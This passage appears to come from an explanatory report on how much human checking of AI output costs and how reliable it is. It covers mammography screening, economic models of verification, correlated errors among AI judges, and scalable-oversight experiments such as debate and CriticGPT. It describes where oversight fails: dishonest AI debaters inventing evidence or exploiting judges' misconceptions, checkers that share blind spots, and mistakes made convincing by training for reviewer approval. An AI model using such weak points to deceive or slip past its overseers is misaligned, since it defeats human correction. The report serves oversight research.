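The saving came from removing a second reader. A radiologist still looked at every woman's images, so MASAI is not evidence for removing the only human check. A company where at most one engineer reads each change has no second reading to remove.

Breast cancer is also a known target. Transpara's developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations, which included over 10,000 biopsy-confirmed cancers. In the trial, biopsies and two years of follow-up revealed most of the cancers, so the researchers could count missed cancers as well as detected ones. Unlike contraband in a smuggler's bag, tumors are not deliberately hidden from screeners.

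Some checking of AI output comes close to these conditions. If an AI system matches invoices to orders, the possible errors are well known, and complaints and year-end accounts will expose many of the ones checkers miss. Checking an AI system's research plan for subtle flaws is much further from these conditions, because a flaw may be of a new kind and may never be discovered. If developers have trained the system to win reviewers' approval, its mistakes may also be unusually convincing.

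The trial was also limited to one brand of mammography machine, one AI product and 16 mostly experienced radiologists. A hospital with different machines or less experienced staff should compare its own results before it drops the second reader.

### Monitoring AI that is usually right

When an AI system is nearly always right, its errors are rare targets, and the person checking its output has good reason to trust it. Complacency means accepting a machine's output with little checking because it has usually been right before.

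MASAI's radiologists don't seem to have accepted the software's alarms blindly. They were told to recall women in the highest-risk 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of those women. Lång and colleagues took the unchanged false-alarm rate as a sign that the software hadn't made radiologists too trusting, but warned that reliance could grow if radiologists came to see the system as safe. The unchanged rate is reassuring only about alarms, because radiologists could also rely too much on low scores and pass those images too quickly. That error can be detected only from the interval cancers.

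Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, reviewed research on doctors who use AI and found that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Doctors trained in AI literacy still followed wrong advice. Sánchez treats these results as preliminary because they come from single studies or from designs with important limitations.

A tool can raise average detection and still make people worse at catching its errors. Suppose a radiologist working alone catches 80% of cancers. With AI, the radiologist catches 90% of those the software marks but only 50% of those it misses. If the software marks a share *a* of cancers, the overall detection rate is

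0.9*a* + 0.5(1 − *a*)

This is above 80% whenever *a* is more than 75%. With software that marks 93% of cancers, overall detection rises to 87%, so the hospital should use it. But the radiologist now misses half of the cancers that the software misses, up from a fifth before, assuming those cancers are no harder to detect than the rest. When someone's job is to catch an AI system's mistakes, that miss rate matters more than the overall detection rate.

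An employer can measure that figure by planting wrong AI suggestions in a test set and having some people judge the same items without suggestions. Average accuracy in ordinary work won't reveal it, because someone who always agrees with a usually correct AI will also score well.

Relying on AI may also weaken the skill needed to check it. In one before-and-after study that Sánchez cites, doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted AI and 22.4% afterward. Other changes in patients or workload could have contributed. A randomized trial found that AI, while in use, raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. A clinic that adopts the tool might therefore schedule some sessions without it to measure doctors' unaided detection and give them practice.

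People can also trust AI too little. In a randomized trial of diagnostic reasoning, doctors with access to GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 76%, against 74% for doctors without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Many of the doctors must have ignored or overruled good answers. Test sets for reviewers should therefore include difficult items that the AI got right, so the employer can also count how often reviewers reject correct work.

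## Economic models of scarce human checking time

A company can double its AI system's output in a day, but doubling its supply of experienced engineers or radiologists takes much longer. Two economic models from 2026 are based on this difference. One compares the cost of doing a task with the cost of checking it, and the other treats checkers as a team with a queue of work.

### Two cost curves and four kinds of task

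Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give every task two costs:

- cost of automating = difficulty of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)
- cost of verifying = checker's wage × feedback delay ÷ checker's experience

The feedback delay is the time before a mistake becomes apparent. A compiler reports a programming error in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to fail. More computing power makes every task cheaper to automate, but it is not a factor in the cost of verifying.

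The formula for verification cost includes wages for the whole delay because Catalini and colleagues count the time during which someone is responsible for an undetected mistake. A radiologist reads a mammogram in about a minute, but under this formula the check is very expensive because a missed cancer can take two years to appear. The result is therefore closer to the cost of being responsible for a decision than to the labor cost of making it.

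AI takes over a task when automating it costs less than paying a person. People can check the result when verifying costs less than the company is willing to spend. These two conditions produce four kinds of task (the examples are illustrative):

| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is cheaper** | "Safe industrial": matching invoices to orders | "Runaway risk": long-term business strategy |
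| **People are cheaper** | "Human artisan": repairing a leaking pipe | "Pure tacit": mentoring a new manager |

Catalini and colleagues summarize the danger as a "measurability gap", the share of tasks AI can do cheaply minus the share people can afford to check. This gap can understate the danger. Suppose AI can do 60 of 100 tasks cheaply and people can afford to check 60, but only 30 tasks are in both groups. The gap is zero, yet AI does 30 tasks that nobody can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that these unchecked tasks are the real source of risk, but their equation for how AI drifts away from human intentions still uses the gap.

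The model assumes the wage, the checking budget and the growth of computing power rather than estimating them from data. Under these assumptions, AI eventually becomes the cheaper option for every task, while human experience limits how much people can check. The result follows almost directly from leaving computing power out of the formula for verification, so the model makes the consequences of scarce checking precise but can't establish that checking will stay scarce.

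### Why a company may skip the check

Unchecked AI work can look finished, meet its targets and still fail to do what people wanted. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Trojan Horse" externality and measure it as

harmful work = (1 − *τ*) × (1 − *s*) × *L*

*L* is the amount of AI work, *s* is the share that people can verify, and *τ* is how closely the AI follows human intentions, from 0 to 1. With 1,000 hours of AI work, 60% of it verified and *τ* at 0.9, 40 hours are harmful. The formula assumes that checkers catch all the harmful work they examine. If they catch only 80% of it, the figure rises to 52 hours.

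The company chooses its checking budget to minimize the cost of checking plus what it pays for harm. In the running example of AI-drafted replies, catching a fault costs $125. If a missed fault does $500 of damage but costs the company only $50, the company saves $75 by letting it through, while society as a whole loses $375. If the company pays nothing for the damage, it minimizes its costs by spending as little on checking as possible.

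Competition can make this worse, because a company that develops better checking tools or uncovers a new kind of failure bears the whole cost, while its rivals also benefit. Catalini and colleagues recommend strict liability and compulsory insurance, which would make companies pay for more of the harm. According to Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, they expect some companies to compete by selling insured results, a business Catalini calls "liability as a service".

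This argument is convincing where the harm falls on outsiders. It is much weaker for a fault that crashes the company's own product, because the company already has good reason to look for it. Liability also works only if someone eventually notices the fault and traces it to the company, which is hardest for the mistakes that worry Catalini and colleagues most, those that take a long time to surface.

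### Where future checkers come from

People learn to check work partly by doing it. If AI takes over the tasks that juniors used to learn from, there may be fewer experts to check AI later. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop" and model it as

yearly change in experience = hands-on work + simulated practice − *d* × existing experience

where *d* is the rate at which experience fades or leaves with departing staff. Experience settles at (work + practice) ÷ *d*. If *d* is 10% a year and people spend half their time on hands-on work, experience settles at 5. If AI cuts that work to a fifth of their time, experience eventually falls to 2. At a fixed wage, checking then costs two and a half times as much, but the change is slow. After five years experience has fallen only to 3.8, and checking costs about 31% more.

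Catalini and colleagues derive the loss of experience from the assumption that AI displaces hands-on work. As evidence of displacement, they cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace work rather than to assist with it. This is worrying for hiring, but it doesn't measure how well anyone can check work. The fall in doctors' unaided detection at colonoscopy clinics that had adopted AI is more direct evidence of lost skill, though those doctors were already trained.

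In the equation, people also gain no experience from checking. That is implausible for code review, which is one of the ways junior developers learn. If checking taught people as much as doing the work, moving them to checking would not reduce the experience they gain.

The junior-loop result also depends on wages being fixed. Elsewhere in the paper, Catalini and colleagues assume that experts' pay rises faster than their expertise. Under that assumption, their formula implies the opposite, that checking becomes cheaper when experience falls.

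They also describe a "codifier's curse", in which experts' corrections become training data for the systems that replace them, much as Meta trained its models on moderators' past decisions. An expert gains little by refusing to provide corrections, because a competitor will sell the same knowledge.

### The value of another minute of review

Bartolucci and Vivo model a team that checks AI drafts, where an error that gets past the reviewer may come back later as repair work. After *r* hours of review, the chance that a draft still contains an undetected error is

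*p*(*r*) = *p*∞ + (*p*₀ − *p*∞)e^(−*κr*)

Here *p*₀ is the chance of an error in an unread draft, and *p*∞ is the chance that remains however long the reviewer looks. The difference between them is the part that review can remove. *κ* is the reviewer's skill, and the higher it is, the more of the removable errors each hour removes. Suppose *p*₀ is 20%, *p*∞ is 2% and *κ* is 4 per hour.

| Minutes of review | Drafts with an undetected error | Detection rate |
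|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 15 | 8.6% | 57% |
| 30 | 4.4% | 78% |
| 60 | 2.3% | 88% |

The first 15 minutes of inspection reduce risk by more than 11 percentage points, and the next 15 by only about 4. The detection rate never exceeds 90%, however long inspectors look. The formula leaves out false alarms, which can increase when inspectors look for too long, and it also ignores fatigue.

### Why a nearly full schedule means long waits

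If tasks arrive at random, the average wait before someone starts on one is

*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *c*²)/2 × average time per task

*ρ* is utilization, the share of time the team is busy, and *c*² measures how much the time per task varies. The factor *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) is 4 at 80% utilization, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%.

If a reviewer's checks average five minutes and vary enough that *c*² is 1, then with 9.6 items arriving an hour the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and the average wait is 20 minutes. With 11.4 items an hour, the reviewer is busy 95% of the time and the average wait is 95 minutes. A 19% increase in work makes the wait almost five times as long. If an oversight budget includes no spare hours, either delays will be long or reviewers will be under pressure to hurry.

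### When faster drafts lengthen the queue

The variation term explains how AI can save time on the average task and still lengthen the queue. In Bartolucci and Vivo's main example, doing a task by hand takes an hour, with little variation. With AI, a person reviews each draft for half an hour, and 15% of drafts contain an error that escapes review and takes an average of 2 hours and 20 minutes to repair. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes, but the occasional long repair delays every task behind it.

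AI shortens the average wait only if

(1 + *c*²_AI) / (1 + *c*²_manual) < (*t*_manual/*t*_AI)² × (1 − *ρ*_AI) / (1 − *ρ*_manual)

where *t* is the average time per task. The left side is the increase in variation, and the right side is how much extra variation the time saving can offset. In the example the left side is about 2.05. When the manual team is half busy, the right side is only 1.59, so the queue gets longer. When the manual team is 90% busy, it is 3.25, and the queue gets shorter.

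| Tasks arriving per hour | Average wait, manual | Average wait, with AI | Wait plus work, manual | Wait plus work, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 min | 42 min | 93 min | 93 min |
| 0.6 | 50 min | 60 min | 110 min | 111 min |
| 0.9 | 297 min | 187 min | 357 min | 238 min |

AI lengthens the wait below about 0.76 tasks an hour and shortens it above that rate. The added wait is at most about ten minutes, and AI saves nine minutes of work per task, so the total time is never more than about a minute longer. In this example, the longer wait is nearly harmless, and AI helps a great deal when the team is busy. The harm could be serious if repairs were rarer and much longer.

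AI can also help a team keep up with work that would otherwise pile up. If 1.1 of these one-hour tasks arrive every hour, people working by hand can never catch up. Sending at least 61% of the tasks through AI brings the workload back within capacity, but only because review and expected repairs together take less than an hour per task. A manager who leaves out repairs done by another department will overestimate the benefit.

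### Why overloaded reviewers check less

A reviewer with a long queue has to weigh the value of checking a draft against the delay to everything behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo show that the reviewer should check a draft only if its chance of containing an error is above

*θ*/(*κK*)

where *θ* is the cost of an hour of the reviewer's time, including the delay to other tasks, and *K* is the loss if an error escapes. With *κ* at 4, *K* at $1,000 and *θ* at $120, the threshold is 3%. If a backlog pushes *θ* up to $600, it rises to 15%. A draft with a 10% chance of error would get a check on a quiet day and none on a busy one. A draft with a 30% chance would get 35 minutes on the quiet day and 10 on the busy one.

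Reviewers in this model are never lazy or tired, so telling them to be more careful wouldn't help. The manager has to add capacity, reduce the number of drafts or improve *κ*. The policy also depends on the reviewer estimating *K* accurately. If most of the loss falls on outsiders and the company ignores it, the estimate is too low and the reviewer skips too many drafts, even on quiet days.

Bartolucci and Vivo haven't calibrated the model to a real workplace. They treat AI quality as fixed and reviewers as interchangeable, but AI might relieve junior staff while overloading the few seniors who can approve difficult work.

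In *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, Arslan (2026) simulated an overloaded review team with GPT-4o-mini agents. The agents assigned scarce hospital beds to pairs of patients who were identical except for one characteristic, such as nationality. Separate agents then audited the decisions. When the auditors could review only one case per turn, the share of biased decisions they reviewed fell from 100% to 65.6%. They caught 85.7% of the biased decisions they reviewed, compared with 81.6% without the limit, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewing the riskiest-looking cases first raised the share reviewed to 91.7%.

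The simulation is a good reason to measure coverage and detection separately, but it is weak evidence that overload leaves judgment intact. The limit reduced how many cases the auditors could open, not how long they had for each, and the auditors were software, which doesn't get tired. Patent examiners still have to decide every application when their hours are cut, so their judgment can suffer instead of their coverage. The results under overload also come from only 32 biased pairs.

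### Checking can get cheaper too

In both models, human time is the scarce resource, but AI reduces the time that checking takes. In the Swedish mammography trial, AI cut radiologists' readings by 44%. In Bartolucci and Vivo's formula, a tool that doubles *κ* halves both the time a reviewer needs to reach a given detection rate and the risk threshold for a given *θ*.

Whether this is enough depends on growth rates. *Flow-by-Flow* calculates that if the amount of work to review grows by 30% a year, a one-time doubling of review capacity postpones overload by 2.6 years. If capacity starts at twice the workload and grows by 20% a year against the same 30% growth in work, it stays sufficient for almost nine years. If capacity grows as fast as the work, overload never arrives. The pessimistic conclusion therefore requires checking to improve more slowly than production for a long time, and neither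 economic model shows that it will.

Catalini and colleagues partly avoid the objection by how they define verification. Once a machine can do a check, such as running a software test, they reclassify it as production. Verification then includes only the checks that still need a human, so cheaper machine checking can't count against the claim that verification is scarce. The definition doesn't settle how much human checking remains, which is the practical question.

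Checking a proof in mathematics now requires very little human time. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and a small program at its core, the kernel, checks every logical step. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a complete Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry. Roughly 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. A participant in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024) had called it hopeless to get people to formalize the proof and suggested it as a challenge for AI.

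The kernel has checked the 43.1 million lines, so nobody has to read them. At the 400 lines an hour often recommended for code review, reading them would take one person about 54 years of full-time work and cost $12.9 million at an expert's rate of $120 an hour.

The work also found faults that human readers had missed. Most were small, but Axiom had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The theorem is true, but its published proof was wrong, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it by another route, which they describe in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

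People must still confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. If someone defined one of the families on the list so loosely that every group belonged to it, the theorem would be trivial, and Lean would correctly accept its proof. In *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, van Doorn (2019) wrote the statement without any proof by having Lean accept any claim marked "omitted" as true. That was reasonable in a project about the statement alone, but a reader of a finished proof has to make sure no such shortcut remains.

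The work in this human check grows with the number of definitions behind the statement, not with the length of the proof, and mathematicians can make it easier. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a translation of a 7,500-page algebraic geometry reference, with permanent tags that link the formal version to the text mathematicians already know. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) builds many of the groups on the classification's list and proves that they have the expected sizes and properties, a test that a wrong definition would probably fail.

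Few jobs have a specification exact enough for formal verification. A program can meet its written requirements perfectly even when those requirements are wrong, and nobody can write a formal definition of a helpful reply to a customer. Where no exact specification exists, a checker that costs less than a person would have to be another AI model, which can also make mistakes.

### Do AI checkers miss the same faults?

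Catalini and colleagues expect AI checkers to create false confidence because they share blind spots with the AI whose work they check. Their model includes a penalty for this, which they assume is much greater than 1 but don't estimate.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often AI judges make the same errors when choosing the better of two answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If each judge is wrong 8% of the time, an independent second judge would catch 92% of the first one's mistakes, but one that shares mistakes 7.7 times as often would catch only about 38%.

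Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × average correlation)

By this measure, the three leading models are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues also made ten judges by prompting each of five weaker models in two ways. Those ten had an average correlation of 0.21 and are equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Mixing strong and weak models raised the number to 3.8, but a majority vote of the mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone, so the added independence did not make up for the weaker models' lower accuracy.

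Some of the 0.56 may come from the test. When a question has only two possible answers, two judges who are both wrong must agree, and if the answer key is wrong, every good judge appears to make the same mistake. But models also share errors when there is more than one wrong answer to choose from. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites research by Kim and colleagues on mostly multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

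Models seem especially poor at rejecting their own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had produced them. Each accepted its own wrong answers more readily than other models', even after adjustment for how lenient each judge was. This favors using a different model as the checker.

Song tested that approach on 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material caught 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one review with one by a different model raised this to 56.7%. That wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the different model, so the gain may have come from that model's greater ability rather than its independence. Planted errors may also differ from those a model makes by itself, in which case the test understates shared blind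 spots.

How much AI judges' mistakes overlap varies a lot by task. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the mistakes of three leading models overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. If overlap means the share of all mistakes that both models made, the comparable figure for Hossain and colleagues' judges is about 45%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper kind of AI judge. Some of these may count as errors only because the human raters followed unwritten conventions that no AI checker could have known.

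An employer therefore has to test a checker on the faults that the employer's own AI system makes, using a sample that trusted people have judged. Suppose the system produces 100,000 items a year, 2% of them faulty. An AI checker that costs 2 cents an item and catches 40% of the faults would find 800 for $2,000, or $2.50 each. Human checkers who cost $2 an item and catch 80% would find 1,600 for $200,000. Adding the AI check is clearly a bargain. Replacing people with it saves $198,000 but misses 800 more faults, so it is worthwhile only if each missed fault does less than about $248 of damage. A company that bears only a tenth of the damage would make the switch even if each missed fault did nearly $2,500 of damage.

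## Human time in debate and AI-assisted critique experiments

An employer can combine a cheap AI checker with an expensive human one. In debate and assisted critique, two of the best-known forms of scalable oversight, AI systems do most of the searching for faults and a person makes the decision. Whether this saves money depends on how many hours the person spends and how often the decision is right.

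### What the AI does and what people still do

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. In a typical experiment it works like this:

1. Two copies of an AI system each get one of two answers to defend.
2. Both write an opening argument without seeing the other's.
3. They reply to each other for several rounds, quoting evidence where they can.
4. A person who couldn't have answered the question alone reads the exchange and picks an answer.

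A developer can then train the system by rewarding whichever debater the judge picked. The developer hopes that honesty becomes the winning strategy, because an opponent can expose a lie. This works only if it is harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one.

In assisted critique, an AI system produces work and a second model, the critic, lists the work's faults. A person decides which faults are real, adds any the critic missed, and grades the work. The grade can also serve as a training reward.

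Both methods leave people with more to do than the final decision:

| Human work | Debate | Assisted critique |
|---|---|---|
| Judging | Reading both sides and choosing | Sorting real faults from false alarms |
| Writing rules | Setting length limits and standards of evidence | Defining a serious fault and a quibble |
| Supplying trusted answers | Finding questions with known answers | Planting known faults in sound work |
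| Training judges | Giving practice, feedback and tests | Finding reviewers who know the subject |

### Debates about an unread story

To test debate, researchers need questions that the judge can't answer but the debaters can. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used hard comprehension questions about science fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. The debaters had the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine. Nineteen people took part as debaters and judges, including 12 members of New York University's debate team and six of the researchers.

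The experiment compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would arise about 4% of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so debate gave no benefit.

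Michael and colleagues report that debates were about a third shorter than consultancies, measured in rounds. Debaters wrote more in each round, however, and the published averages imply that a judge had about 3,600 characters of argument to read in a debate and 4,000 in a consultancy, a saving of only 11%. The judges earned an hourly wage, but the paper gives neither the rate nor the minutes per session, so readers can't calculate the cost of a correct answer.

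It does put a price on the judge's time in another way. Judges competed on a leaderboard, with

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × extra rounds

A judge who immediately answered "50-50" would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates, but between −1.16 and −1.24 in human consultancy and both GPT-4 conditions. Judges in those three conditions picked the right answer about three times in four, but the time penalty and some overconfident mistakes outweighed what they had learned.

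Anyone who manages checkers would recognize the judges' mistakes. In 38% of the wrongly decided human debates, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side. In 25%, the judge stopped after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. Michael and colleagues suspect that judging another round took effort their penalty didn't account for. They suggest requiring another round after the first one and after any change of mind, which would be an easy rule to adopt.

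An earlier experiment by Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from debates of one or two turns. Its judges had 90 seconds to skim the passage themselves. It is unclear whether this time limit explains the result, because the debates were also shorter and the judges couldn't ask questions.

### A thousand hours of judging

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar stories with AI debaters and paid annotators in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The researchers recruited 30 judges and kept 21, based on how well the judges agreed with one another and explained their decisions. Judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help.

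Annotators spent more than 1,000 hours on the project and made 6,476 judgments, an average of at least nine minutes per judgment. Each judgment cost about $3.70 at $24 an hour, or $18.50 at an expert's rate of $120. Debate produced 28 more correct answers per 100 questions than guessing without help, so each additional correct answer cost at least $13 at the lower rate.

Reading the story instead would have taken the judges about 21 minutes at 240 words a minute, and people who had read the stories without a time limit scored 89% on a similar set of questions. Debate therefore gave nearly the same accuracy in perhaps half the time. But someone who has read a story can answer several questions about it, so with five questions per story, reading would take less time overall. Debate should save much more time when the source is a million lines of code or a whole scientific literature, but these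 experiments didn't test that.

Letting judges question the debaters did not improve accuracy, so a project can save that labor by having judges read a finished transcript. The judges also knew fairly well when they were unsure. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions and got 94% of those right, which implies about 77% accuracy on the rest. A project could send only the less confident judgments to more judges.

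Pooling several judges' answers to the same question and weighting them by confidence raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Using six judges takes six times as much human time. Khan and colleagues don't know whether pooling mainly corrected for the judges' mistakes or for bad luck with a particular debate.

The debates in both experiments relied on verified quotations. When Khan and colleagues removed them in a test with AI judges, accuracy fell because a dishonest debater could invent a different story. Any real use of debate needs an equivalent, such as a program the debaters can run or a database they can't alter, and someone has to build and maintain it.

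### Debates without a source to quote

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested a harder and more current case in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about subjects such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and supersonic aircraft. The 507 human judges were online participants with no special knowledge. The researchers balanced each group so that about half began with a false belief about the subject. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

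Among the 92 people who judged a single debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51% to 49%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The final score of 58% is less impressive than the 16-point rise, because the margin of error with 92 judges is about 10 points, which makes the score compatible with coin-tossing. The debate group also started lower, and the difference between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance. But two further groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it. Across all three groups, the share of the 324 participants who were right rose from 48% to 59%, with 58 people switching to the right answer and 25 switching away from it. This is good evidence that debate helps, though about two in five judges still had the wrong answer.

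Group discussion did not make judges more accurate. After reading the debate, small groups talked for three to ten minutes with a coordinator present, and accuracy went from 63% to 62%. Combining three people's separate votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65%. An employer who can pay several judges should therefore combine their separate votes instead of having them discuss the debate.

| Study | Judges | Right with debate | Right with consultancy | Time and pay |
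|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 19, who also debated | 84% | 74% | Hourly pay, but no rate or minutes |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 | 88% | 78% | At least 9 minutes per judgment |
| Carro and colleagues | 92 and 80 | 58% (41% before) | 49% (51% before) | Average of £16.93 and £11.48 an hour |

If one of Carro and colleagues' judgments took five minutes, it would cost about £1.40 at the debate group's rate. The large difference in accuracy between this study and the other two is probably due more to the verified quotations than to the judges, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

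### CriticGPT and the fifty-minute review

In the most detailed study of assisted critique, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to find faults in code that ChatGPT had written. They compared it with contractors who helped train ChatGPT and had a median of five years' experience with Python.

Much of the human labor went into supplying trusted answers. Contractors planted subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code, described each one, and checked that an existing AI critic missed it at least one time in three. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Their rankings agreed more closely because they knew where the bug was. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, so this labor seems to have been worth its cost.

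A contractor working alone took a median of about 50 minutes to review one piece of code, which costs $20 at $24 an hour or $100 at $120 an hour. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. On bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself, raters who didn't know who wrote each critique preferred CriticGPT's to the contractor's 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' results mainly to shorter reviews and gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries.

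Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote much more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. They did not catch more bugs than CriticGPT did by itself, but they removed some of its invented bugs and quibbles, so their main contribution was to reduce false alarms. If each contractor still needed 50 minutes, their time cost $20 per program at the lower wage, which is worth paying only if acting on the false alarms would have cost more.

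In a second test, CriticGPT checked for mistakes in ChatGPT training examples that one person had already rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person who read the critique agreed that there was a serious fault 24% of the time. Without critiques, a second person gave "flawless" examples a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. Finding one bad example therefore took about four human reviews with CriticGPT and 17 without it.

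This gain could come from risk-ranked review, since the critic selected which examples people looked at, or from its critiques, which showed them what to look for. Some reviewers may also have accepted critiques describing faults that weren't there, since the examples had no planted faults to check their judgments against. The code was short and could be reviewed without looking through other files, and both critics and the code they check have changed a great deal since 2024.

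This kind of help can also fail. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people checked an AI system's answers, in one case with research guidance from the model that wrote them. It stresses how hard it is to help judges who have already seen an answer from a system they know is usually right.

### Asking a person about one disputed step

In all of these experiments, the judge reads a whole exchange, but in theory debate could be much cheaper. Suppose an AI system writes a scientific review that depends on 10,000 small human judgments, such as whether a source supports a sentence. At five minutes each, making them all would take 833 hours and cost $20,000.

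*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) shows how a person could need to answer only a few of these questions. In a simplified version, the first debater writes down every step, including the answer a person would give to each of the 10,000 questions. The second debater then points to one step it says is wrong, and the person checks only that step, which takes five minutes and costs $2. An honest opponent can show where the first debater cheated, but no opponent can point to a wrong step if the first debater was honest.

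The formal definition limits three quantities: the debaters' computing time, the judge's computing time, and *q*, the number of questions put to a person. The honest debater must win more often than not against any opponent, however powerful. The method is "doubly efficient" because honest debaters need only a practical amount of computing time, while *q* grows more slowly than the task and ideally stays constant.

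Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how much of the debate the judge has to inspect. For a computation with *S* simple logical steps, the number of bits is at most

log₂ *S* + 3

The logarithm is the length of the second debater's pointer to the disputed step, and the other three bits are that step's two inputs and its output. The total is about 23 bits for a million steps and about 43 for a trillion.

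These numbers measure how much the judge reads rather than how much labor judging takes. Reading a bit of an address takes almost no time, but judging whether an experiment supports a conclusion may take an expert all afternoon. The result also assumes debaters of unlimited ability and a judge who applies an exact rule. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list more limited debaters and questions about human values among the open problems.

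### When nobody can find the wrong step

Debaters can only point out mistakes they can find. In debates about physics problems, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano saw people build long arguments that both sides knew were wrong, but neither side could identify the faulty step. Michael and colleagues didn't find this to be a significant problem in their debates about stories, where a quotation could settle many disputes.

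*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers as the 2023 paper, changes the second debater's job. The first debater, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims, and the second, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. The process repeats on a claim whose probability the prover disputes, until the final round, when the claims are small enough for a person to judge. This is the only round that uses human judgment. The estimator never has to locate the error, because it can express doubt by slightly lowering its probabilities for many claims.

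This works only if tiny changes in those probabilities don't much affect the main conclusion, a condition called stability. An argument of 100 independent steps that must all hold is unstable, because its conclusion is 37% likely if each step is 99% likely, but 90% likely if each is 99.9% likely. No human judge can reliably tell 99% from 99.9%, and even a perfect checker would need several hundred examples to do so. A conclusion with several independent lines of support is much more stable. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which studies this condition, says the newer protocol covers a broader class of problems than doubly-efficient debate.

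### Random mistakes and shared ones

Both protocols treat the person as an "oracle" that answers any small question by a fixed rule. They guarantee that the debate reaches the conclusion those answers imply. If the answers are wrong, an honest debater who predicts them correctly will still lead the debate to the wrong conclusion.

Real judges are less consistent. The mammogram readers in the English trial became less willing to recall women as they worked through a batch, so the decision on a doubtful case could depend on when it came up. Quotas could have a similar effect on a debate judge. But debate avoids one problem of screening. In these experiments, one of the two answers was always wrong, so judges never got used to seeing no faults.

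The theory partly addresses unreliable judges. The 2023 definition doesn't require the honest side to win every time, so a protocol can allow for chance and repeat a judgment to make it more reliable. If a judge is right 80% of the time and mistakes are independent, a majority vote over five judgments is right 94% of the time.

Repeating judgments doesn't help when a question misleads every judge. Suppose judges are still right 80% of the time on average, but they all share a misconception about one question in ten, and their other mistakes are independent.

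| Judges voting | Right if all mistakes are independent | Right if one question in ten misleads everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 87% |
| 5 | 94% | 89% |
| 11 | 99% | 90% |

In the second case, the last six judges add one percentage point of accuracy and more than double the cost. The two cases look identical with one judge, so an employer can't tell from average accuracy whether hiring more judges will help. The employer could find out by testing several judges on questions with known answers. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, 29% of the wrongly decided debates involved a dishonest debater appealing to the judge's mistaken intuition, which other judges might well share.

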